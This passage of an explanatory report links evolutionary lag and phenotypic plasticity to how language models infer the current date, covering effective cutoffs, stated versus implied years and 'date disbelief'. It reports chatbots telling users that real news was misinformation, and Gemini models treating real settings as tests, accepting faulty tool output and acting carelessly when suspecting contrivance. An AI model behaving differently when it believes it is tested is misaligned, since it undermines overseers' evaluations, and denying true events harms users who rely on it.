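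Pagel and colleagues describe the survivors as keeping up with the optimum, by which they mean that the gap had almost stopped growing. It grew by about three millionths of a standard deviation per generation on average, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations over 240,000 generations. This fits the model's prediction that the lag settles at a constant size.

The simulations made survival easier by refilling each population to 1,000 after every generation, however many individuals had died, so a population disappeared only when almost none survived. Field data suggest that few real populations recover from losing more than half their members in a generation. When Pagel and colleagues counted such a loss as extinction, the median survival time fell from 141 generations to 47. On the other hand, the simulations had no migration or plasticity, so the 2 to 4 per cent range is best read as a typical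 limit on genetic change alone.

Some wild birds already seem to exceed this limit. Pagel and colleagues examined 25 bird populations whose seasonal timing, such as arrival or laying dates, had moved earlier as the climate warmed. The median change was 2.2 per cent of a standard deviation per year, or 4 to 9 per cent per generation if a generation lasts two to four years. Either these populations are under severe strain or much of the change is not genetic.

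### How plasticity shrinks the lag

A female great tit can lay earlier in a warm spring and later in a cold one without any change in her genes. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added this kind of response to the moving-optimum model. If each degree of warming moves the best laying date by *B* days and an individual bird adjusts by *b* days, evolution has to make up only the difference, *B* − *b*.

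If plasticity covers four-fifths of the movement in the earlier example, the part left to evolution falls from 0.05 to 0.01 per generation. The lag drops from 2.05 to 0.41, and the loss of log fitness from 0.10 to 0.004. The population also evolves more slowly, because selection on its genes is weaker.

The benefit grows steeply as the response nears the right size. If plasticity has no drawbacks, the critical rate of warming is proportional to 1/(*B* − *b*), so a response half the right size doubles the rate, while one 90 per cent of the right size multiplies it by ten. But plasticity can have drawbacks, such as the energy needed to maintain the senses and physiology behind it. If these are large enough, an intermediate response does best. Chevin and colleagues cite a review that found such drawbacks to be common but small.

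Great tits show how much a population's ability to keep up can depend on plasticity. Their chicks eat caterpillars, which appear earlier in warm springs. In one population that biologists have followed for 60 years, the average laying date has moved earlier by about 2 per cent of a standard deviation per year, or 4 to 6 per cent per generation. Researchers who study the birds think plasticity can explain the whole trend so far. Pagel and colleagues report predictions that the birds could withstand warming of at most nearly 0.5°C per year with their present plasticity, and 0.028°C per year with none. The world is warming by about 0.02°C per year.

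The higher figure is hard to believe. It requires birds to keep adjusting by the same number of days per degree in springs warmer than any they have known, without any loss of fitness from doing so. Chevin and colleagues note that many plastic responses probably reach a physiological limit in extreme conditions, and that biologists know little about how animals respond outside the usual range.

A Dutch population of great tits already breeds at the wrong time for its food supply. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study which predicted that this mismatch would grow despite plasticity. Even under mild climate change, the part of the optimum's movement that plasticity did not compensate for was close to the fastest rate the population could sustain. Yet Chevin and Bridle report that the population did not shrink, although mistimed laying substantially reduced the number of young. The remaining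 young faced less competition, so a larger share of them survived to join the breeding population. The lag load reduced breeding success, but the birds had produced more young than they needed to replace themselves, which made up for the loss.

### When the cue becomes unreliable

A plastic response depends on a cue that comes before the conditions it predicts. A great tit has to lay her eggs weeks before her chicks need caterpillars, so she uses early spring temperature as her cue. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity* (2013) treats the reliability of a cue as a correlation between the environment when the trait is set and the environment when selection acts. If that correlation weakens, the animal still adjusts, but often by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

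This can make plasticity worse than no plasticity. Suppose the optimum and the cue each vary from year to year with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is *r*. An animal that ignores the cue has an average squared error of 1. One that moves its trait by a fraction *b* of the cue has an error of 1 − 2*br* + *b*², which is smallest when *b* equals *r*. With a correlation of 0.9, the best response is 0.9 and the error is 0.19. If the correlation falls to 0.3 and the animal still responds at 0.9, the error rises to 1.27, so it would do better to ignore the cue. The best response would now be 0.3, with an error of 0.91.

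Kopp and Matuszewski describe simulations with the same pattern. Plasticity lowered the risk of extinction in a fluctuating environment, but it did harm once the response was stronger than the cue's reliability justified. Experiments also support the link between predictability and survival. In one that Chevin and Bridle describe, researchers exposed the micro-alga *Dunaliella salina* to random changes in salinity. Populations grew faster and died out less often when each salinity level better predicted the next.

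Evolution can weaken a response that has become too strong. *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments* reports this in a long-term laboratory experiment. But such weakening requires individuals to differ genetically in how strongly they respond, and some populations may lack these differences. *Strong phenotypic plasticity limits potential for evolutionary responses to climate change* found little genetic variation in the seasonal response of a species that relies heavily on seasonal cues. If the cues shift, such a species could keep its old response long after it stops being useful.

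## How a model forms its picture of the current date

A language model has no clock, so unless its prompt includes the date, its only evidence about the present is its training text. That text comes from many different years and, as *Set the Clock* (2024) points out, usually has no label showing when it was written. The model's "present" is therefore a mixture of past dates, each weighted by how much of the training text reflects it. Older dates often get more weight than the developer's stated cutoff suggests.

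### Old pages in new crawls

Developers gather much of their pretraining text from web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it reaches. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly publishes new collections of pages. Each collection contains pages that were online at the time, so a page last edited in 2009 can appear in a crawl from 2023.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of the pages in C4, a training dataset of text filtered from an April 2019 web crawl. It used the date when the Internet Archive first recorded each of a million randomly sampled addresses. About 92 per cent dated from 2011 to 2019, and a noticeable share of the rest was ten to twenty years old at the time of the crawl. These ages are rough, because the archive sometimes records a page months after it appears and had no record of about a third of the addresses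 in C4.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, and a way to measure it, in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average −log *p*, the quantity that pretraining reduces. It is low when a model predicts a text well. A model that learned mainly from 2019 versions will predict those versions best, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

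The method recovered a known date where the training data was simple. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia learned only from the Pile, a dataset that contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest for that month's articles. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Falcon-RW's effective cutoff was around January 2020, although its data ran to February 2023. Its developers had removed every page from wikipedia.org, but the crawls had picked up copies of the articles on other websites.

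Cheng and colleagues could look for the causes because the developers had published their training data. They searched the data for text resembling each Wikipedia article and matched each result to the closest monthly version of the article. In RedPajama's data, over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. If a fact in a typical article changed at the start of 2023, over 80 per cent of the copies would still give the old fact, and a perfectly pretrained model would assign it a probability above 0.8 if nothing in the prompt indicated a date.

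Developers try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Several copies of the same old article can survive, while the newest version usually appears once. Stricter deduplication doesn't always help. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained on the Pile without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia articles from the web crawl then made up a larger share of the training text.

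All of these models are several years old, and their developers published far more about them than companies publish about current commercial models. In *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that develops the open OLMo models, Marone says the team also analysed closed models but could not verify the results. Companies may now give recent text more weight, but outsiders cannot check the data.

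Old training text also affects a model's answers. *Set the Clock* compiled 20,000 questions whose answers change over time, with the right answer for each year from 2000 to 2023. Llama 2 had training data from as late as 2022, but it mostly answered with facts from around 2019. Extra training made models use more recent knowledge, even when the questions did not mention a date. This suggests that the newer facts were already in the weights, but that the models had defaulted to older ones because those were more common.

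### Why the last months are thinly covered

Even a crawl with no outdated copies would contain little about the most recent months. People keep writing about a period long after it ends, in reviews, court judgments, histories and passing references. As a simplified example, if the text about any month appeared at a steady rate over the following two years, training data that stopped at the end of June would contain about 4 per cent of the eventual text about May, 25 per cent of the text about the previous December and 50 per cent of the text about the previous June. News reports appear much faster than this, but later writing still adds to them.

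van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often phrases such as "In 2015" occurred in the training text of OLMo2, a model with a training cutoff of December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the large web collection that supplied the first stage of pretraining. In the smaller, more carefully chosen collection for the second stage, it was 2010.

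The date Anthropic lists for the end of a model's reliable knowledge can be earlier than the date its training data ends. Thin coverage of recent months would help explain this gap. In the company's table from spring 2026, the gap was five months for Haiku 4.5, but another model had none.

A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it, and advises researchers who test forecasting to leave a margin after the cutoff. Its example is weak. A model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onwards gave the correct date of Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that month, but it may have guessed, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

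### Testing models with dated news

The perplexity method requires access to a model's probabilities, which limits it to open models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions instead. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. Each was a question that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

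Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500 questions. Pęzik and colleagues then put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that detects sudden changes in the average. The algorithm adds a break only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh a fixed penalty, and it can find several breaks in one model's scores. The table compares the breaks with the cutoffs that developers announced and the dates that models gave when asked.

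| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
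| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The announced cutoff was accurate for GPT-4o and Grok 4, but about ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B. The cutoffs the models gave when asked were often less accurate. Grok 4, for example, answered questions about late 2024 well but gave a cutoff a year earlier.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023, followed by training on a smaller amount of newer text. But twelve of the 35 models they tested have their first break in February 2023. Those twelve come from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all finished a round of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder from that month, or the companies may have relied on the same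 web data.

Refusals also complicate the results. Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and a refusal lowers the score whether or not the model has the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of the questions before February 2023, 47 per cent of those in the middle period and 95 per cent of those after December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 per cent after its break, so it attempted most questions about events it had little information on. The final drop in a model's scores helps estimate where its usable knowledge ends, but it can't show exactly where its training data ends.

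### The year implied by a verb

News questions measure which events a model can recall, while the verb tense it uses with a year can show which year it treats as the present. English speakers write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2060 there will be" because the tense depends on whether the year lies before or after the time of writing.

van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. These five words took up over 90 per cent of the probability on average for years between 1950 and 2050. The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more likely than the past forms.

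Across the 13 base models tested, which had been through pretraining but not post-training, the associative year differed from the year of the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The two years matched for four models, while the associative year was one or two years early for eight and a year late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to about nine months, although one model, OLMo2-7B, was then wrong by five years.

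On the same models, the perplexity method missed the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average. Cheng and colleagues used it to find which version of Wikipedia a model had mainly learned from, and that version was often much older than the cutoff, so the gap doesn't make it a worse measure. A single model can have several different "presents". RedPajama, for example, has a training cutoff of June 2023, an associative year of 2021 and an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of June 2019.

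The associative year seems to come from how often each verb tense is used about each year in the training text. People tend to use the future tense about a year before it arrives and the past tense afterwards. The associative year falls roughly where the two tenses are equally common. To check this, van Adrichem and colleagues counted verb tenses near mentions of each year in samples of OLMo2's training text, then calculated the associative year from those counts alone.

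| Source of the estimate | First stage of pretraining | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase "In [year] there" | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models and the counts moved forward together when the second collection of text replaced the first. Within each stage, the associative year stayed fairly stable.

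The result also held for other sentence patterns, including some with the verb before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2019". It did not hold when the prompt named an event instead of a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried 29 phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to the 2028 Games, and four versions of OLMo2 preferred the past tense throughout.

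Another test used prompts about the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent Nobel laureate in physics or host of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4 per cent of the prompts. For 81 per cent they gave an outdated answer, and for the other 15 per cent they made one up. Even a model whose verb tenses fit its training cutoff can therefore recall facts that are much older.

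### Where the stated year comes from

People usually find out what year a model assumes it is by asking it. The answer is called the declarative year, and van Adrichem and colleagues measured it by averaging the answers to ten differently worded prompts. After pretraining, the answers from the smaller OLMo2 model, which has one billion parameters (weights), varied widely, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. The model assigned its chosen year a probability of only about 6 per cent.

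Supervised fine-tuning made the model answer 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60 per cent, and later stages of post-training changed this little. The year 2023 also appeared most often in the fine-tuning examples.

Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer directly, which would draw out a year it had already learned, or by supplying the year through the examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on altered examples to distinguish between these explanations. They first removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or above, which left 76 per cent of the data. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19 per cent. A comparison model fine-tuned on the full data answered 2023, with a probability of about 48 per cent.

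They then kept all the examples but shifted every four-digit number in them by a fixed amount. They made eight models this way, with shifts from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven gave exactly the year expected from the shift, and the other was off by one year. A model whose examples were shifted forward 200 years answered 2223.

Fine-tuning on example conversations makes the year a model states consistent, and the dates in those examples largely determine which year it is. A new model fine-tuned on conversations from two years earlier would probably state an old year, however recent its pretraining text was. The stated year is therefore poor evidence of how much a model has learned about recent events.

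### Separate routes inside the model

The two years usually agree after fine-tuning, as if the model stored a single current year and used it for both tasks. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues interfered with OLMo2-7B's workings while it processed prompts.

For the verb task, the researchers ran the model on two sentences with different years, such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". They copied a very small part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see whether the verb changed to match the copied year. They found a part that controlled the tense, located at the year itself and running through many of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Copying a randomly chosen part gave the right tense in only 14 per cent of cases, the same share in which both sentences needed the same tense anyway. The model seems to look up a tense from a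 year much as it looks up a capital from the name of a country.

To find out how the model produces the year it states, the researchers switched off small parts of the network and measured how much the answer changed. Which parts mattered depended on how the question was worded. The first word of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. They found no route through the network that all the questions shared, and none that matched the route for verb tense. They tried only four forms of the question on one model, so their tools may have missed a shared route. But if the model did use a single current year both to state the year and to choose verb tense, changing it should change both answers.

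### Attempts to change the year

van Adrichem and colleagues tried to set the small OLMo2 model to a new year in several ways. The simplest was a system prompt that gave the current year. They first fine-tuned a version of the model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023", so that it would learn to use such a sentence, and then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year in 94.6 per cent of the 351 cases, but its associative year was right in only 1.7 per cent. A version without this special fine-tuning stated the right year about half the time, and its associative year was right in 1.4 per cent of cases.

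They also measured the associative year of the eight models with shifted fine-tuning examples. Finally, they edited the weights directly, with one edit aimed at the stated year and another at verb tense. Each table cell lists the stated year first, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to stated year | Edit to verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
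| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

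Each weight edit changed the year it was meant to change and left the other almost unchanged. Shifted fine-tuning always changed the stated year, but changed the associative year much less reliably. It moved the associative year to 2029, 2040 and 2050 for targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, but left it at 2020 for every earlier target.

The 1.7 per cent success rate may understate how well prompting works in practice. Most of the 351 target years were decades or centuries away, whereas a deployed model usually needs to move forward by a year or two. With a system prompt, the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most twelve of the targets could have succeeded, and about six did. The table has one target a few years ahead, 2029, and prompting produced exactly that year.

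Even that success was partial, because the tense changed at the right year but many of the probabilities for other years were wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues scored how cleanly each model's tenses switched at the target year. A perfect switch scores 0, and a model that always gave both tenses equal probability would score about 0.69. The prompt for 2029 scored 0.91, while the edit to verb tense scored 0.09.

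Larger and newer models followed the prompt more often, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year for every target, and its associative year was right for 53.3 per cent of them, the best result of any model tested. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly, but its associative year was right for only 1.1 per cent. Of Google's four Gemma 3 models, the second smallest did best on the associative year, at 39.9 per cent. Only exact matches counted, so some failures may have been near misses.

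None of these experiments measures harm in use. In the verb test, a model is given three words and only the fourth is examined. A person who asks for a summary or a plan supplies much more text, which often makes the right tense obvious. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether models with an older associative year make more mistakes in such tasks. Finding that a trait does not fit its surroundings, as with the white hares on brown ground, is only part of showing that it does damage.

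### "Is 2027 next year?"

In early January 2026, a user asked Google's AI Overview, the automatic summary above Google's search results, whether 2027 was next year, and it replied that next year was 2026. Mint repeated the search with slightly different wording and got an answer that gave the current year as 2025. An out-of-date current year would explain the first mistake, since 2026 is the year after 2025.

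Other answers contained the right date and were still wrong. Futurism (2026) quoted an AI Overview that correctly gave the current year as 2026 but then said next year was 2028 and 2027 would come after it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that 2027 was not next year, then corrected itself in the next sentence, giving the date as 15 January 2026 and next year as 2027. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, also began with "No" and corrected itself within the same reply. Google's Gemini 3 answered correctly, while NDTV Profit's *'Room For Improvement'* (2026) reported a user's screenshot of Grok getting the question wrong.

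The second kind of mistake could happen if a date in the prompt changes the year a model states but not everything else that depends on the year. Until the end of 2025, the correct answer to "is 2027 next year?" was always no. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so it could begin with the familiar "No" and only afterwards work out the right answer from the date. But a model could also begin with a wrong guess for reasons unrelated to the age of its training text, and AI Overview may have drawn on web pages from the year before. Nobody has traced the cause in any of these systems, and a few screenshots and journalists' tests cannot show how common the error was.

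## Why a model may reject true news

A wrong year is easy to correct if the model accepts the correction, but sometimes the model treats a true date or report from a user or search tool as a mistake, a fiction or a trick. Date disbelief is when a model's reasoning or answer expresses doubt about a true date or a real event after its training cutoff.

### From not knowing to disbelieving

When a model doubts that November 2025 has arrived, the doubt probably comes from how its training text used future dates, since a model can lack information about a month without doubting that it has arrived. Text that ends in January 2025 can still mention November 2025 many times, in sales forecasts, novels, conference schedules and exercises with made-up dates. It can't contain a true account of anything that happened that month, so any passage that described the month's events as past was fiction, a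 test or an error. Once the model is in use, however, most people who describe those events are talking about ordinary life.

A late date used to be a reliable sign that a report was invented. A model that still treats it as one is in something like an evolutionary trap, because it could accept the report or look it up instead. Polarised light misleads mayflies in a similar way when it draws them to asphalt.

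A gap in the model's knowledge can also mislead it. If the United States had captured a foreign president in 2023, thousands of articles in the training text would mention it, so a model with no record of such an event has good grounds to say it didn't happen. But the training text has no record of events after the cutoff, whether real or invented. A model that still treats a missing record as evidence will deny a real new event as confidently as it would deny an invented one from 2023.

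Artificial tests strengthen a model's association between odd dates and made-up scenarios. Developers train and test models in simulated offices and computer systems, where dates are often inconsistent. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes the model's reasoning in one such test. The scenario set the time at 6 am, but an email the model had just sent was stamped 8 am, and the model correctly guessed that the mismatch was a side effect of a simulation. A model that makes the same guess when a real user mentions a real date will be wrong.

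### Why more evidence may not help

Bayes' rule shows how a belief that starts low can stay low despite a lot of good evidence. It multiplies the starting odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Models don't do this calculation when they answer, and all the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a model starts out 2 per cent confident that a late date is real. The odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. Each news item is three times as likely if the date is real as if the date is fake. Five independent items multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, to about 5, which is a probability of 83 per cent. The table compares this model with one that starts at 90 per cent.

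| Independent news items | Starting belief 2% | Starting belief 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 96% |
| 2 | 16% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 36% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 83% | more than 99.9% |

The sceptical model needs at least four items to raise its probability that the date is real above 50 per cent, and four are enough only if it treats them as independent. A person who invents one article about 2025 can invent four more that agree with it. If all five come from a single fabrication, the last four add no evidence, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3 and the probability at 6 per cent.

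A much milder suspicion also weakens the evidence. Suppose the model thinks that, if the date is false, there is a 10 per cent chance that one person made up all the items. The likelihood ratio for five items is then 1 / (0.1/3 + 0.9/243), or 27 instead of 243, and the belief reaches only 36 per cent. A hundred more items would barely help, because the ratio can never exceed 3/0.1, or 30, which corresponds to 38 per cent. To exceed that limit, the model needs evidence from a source that the suspected forger does not control, or a higher starting belief.

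### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model the date. Its pretraining data ran only to 2024, according to BusinessGhana, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed details in the images as proof. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) also reports that the model refused to accept the date.

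Karpathy supplied all the evidence the model saw, so suspicion of him extended to all of it. The model also claimed to see signs of forgery. If a model mistakes details of a genuine photograph for such signs, each new photograph makes it less likely to believe the news.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. With search on, the model found the date and the headlines, accepted them and apologised. This fits the Bayesian account, because a user can't easily forge the results of a search that the model runs. But this is one person's report of one conversation, so it can't show how often the model behaved this way.

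### When search results look simulated

Even with search, a model could still doubt true news. In February 2026, a user who had search switched on published parts of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, the text that the model writes before its answer. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. Asked about the leading language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, though both were real products.

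The clearest case of a model wrongly believing it was being tested came from a question about the vice president hosting a radio show. The model concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was checking how it handled hypothetical events. It treated the current date given in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. If a model suspects that the whole setting is staged, it can imagine a simulated search tool as easily as a forged photograph, so search results can no longer overcome its doubt.

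Even so, the user found Gemini's answers nearly always reasonable. Gemini dealt with the conflict by treating the supplied date as hypothetical and answering as if it were true. A test that scored only final answers would have missed almost all of this disbelief.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, *WIRED* asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, why the United States had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the question to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the event and suggested that the user had seen misinformation or a hypothetical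 scenario. Gary Marcus points out in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

Marcus blames language models themselves, which he describes as stuck at the time of their training, while the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University blames the software that decides when to search. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the center notes that the version of ChatGPT that *WIRED* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, yet ChatGPT gave the right answer on 5 January after searching the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity told *WIRED* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which may have led it to use fewer resources and older data.

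The chatbots lacked the news because they didn't search for it, but that doesn't explain why they denied it. A model with no search results could have answered that it had no information after its cutoff. Perplexity's answer accurately described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", but then used that fact to reject a report about January.

ChatGPT's behaviour also varied over the following days. Marcus got correct answers within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. On 5 January, the day of the Tow Center's successful test, Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots whether Trump had captured Maduro. Most answered accurately, but ChatGPT's answer was ambiguous. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), published in April, reproduces a long argument in which ChatGPT resisted the same news.

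ChatGPT was already denying real events in July 2024. BGR's *ChatGPT told me Kamala is still campaigning for re-election alongside Biden* reported that ChatGPT said Joe Biden was still running for president, a day after he had withdrawn, and denied that anyone had shot Donald Trump, a week after a gunman did. By September 2026, a small test in Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* had found a milder fault in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some answers were out of date even with search on, such as Claude's claim that the iPhone 17 was the newest, but no chatbot denied a real event. The test asked only five questions, too few to show that the problem has gone.

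### Measuring disbelief across models

In the most direct measurement, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote 800 prompts asking a model to summarise documents dated from 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed date disbelief, but Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, did not. The behaviour largely disappeared when the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on Olmo's example conversations. Both versions of Gemini had the same pretraining, so old pretraining text is not enough to cause disbelief. The example conversations also matter, and can pass the habit from one model to another.

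Date disbelief also occurs in models from other developers. A reader of the team's post ran a quick comparison and found it in two of Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model.

Such measurements need a control, because changing a date can alter a model's answers without any disbelief. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six open models test questions whose answers don't depend on the date, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, the answers to a median of 6.6 per cent of the questions switched between right and wrong. The overall score moved by only about 2 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed about as many answers as changing the number of questions processed together. A different answer under a later date is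 thus weak evidence of disbelief unless the model's reasoning or reply expresses doubt.

*CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30 per cent of the time on average. One model, Yi-large, did so more than 95 per cent of the time, so language models can avoid this fault. A model that doesn't mention its cutoff when checking a recent claim tends to judge the claim true or false when it should report that it has no information.

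### What disbelief costs

The Maduro answers wrongly told people who had read accurate news that they had fallen for misinformation. The Tow Center argues that such confident errors may persuade users that someone has manipulated them. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) cites some evidence for this concern, from research in which AI fact checks that wrongly marked true statements as false reduced people's belief in true news.

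In technical work, a model that is wrong about the date can send a person looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A contributor to the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* was troubleshooting a company network. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date on the computer, and the user tried to find out why the date was wrong before realising that the mistake was the model's. Disbelief also uses extra computation even when the final answer is right, because a reasoning model may write many paragraphs about simulations and faulty clocks before addressing the question.

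In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Google's coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references about a current war, but it invented every link. It said it had assumed 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user real links. Models are unreliable at explaining their own mistakes, and the coding agent may have had no search tool. Still, a model that took the task for fiction would naturally make up links.

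The most serious risk is that a model in real use behaves as if it were in a test. Google's safety report describes a test with a faulty calculator, in which Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that in "these environments" it was usually best to accept a tool's strange results, since a later check might require them. A model that reasoned this way while doing a company's accounts would accept wrong figures. Suspecting a test doesn't reliably make a model more careful, either. In other behavioural tests, Gemini took undesired actions even after reasoning that the situation was contrived, and sometimes it took them more often when it suspected this. It tended to treat the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences.

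These tests show separately that a true date can make a model suspect it is being tested and that a model with this suspicion may act less carefully. None of them shows that a late date has led a model to do serious harm in real use.

### The case for some suspicion

People do feed chatbots false news. In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, and ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated them as true, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). The same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was investigating. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Many came from accepting false material too readily. For example, models took an AI-generated picture of the Earth for a photograph from the Artemis II space mission.

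In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured this trust with 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, all after the cutoffs of the six models they tested. Without help, the models answered at most 10 per cent correctly. Lai and Huang then gave them short news-style passages, some true and some containing a planted false answer. They compared an ordinary prompt, which let a model use both the passage and its own knowledge, with one that told it to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline.

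| Model | False answers accepted: ordinary prompt | Checking prompt | Right answers from true passages: ordinary prompt | Checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
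| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models accepted false passages about as readily as true ones. When told to check, three of them accepted fewer false answers, but their right answers fell by even more. In 243 of the 247 cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped accepting the false answer, it declined to answer. o4-mini gave more false answers with the checking prompt, perhaps because the prompt also included an instruction to base the answer on the passage.

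The test was deliberately hard. The true and false passages matched in length and style, and the models could not search, so they had only the content to judge by. Under those conditions, more suspicion can only make a model reject more true and false passages alike. It needs other sources to tell true news from false.

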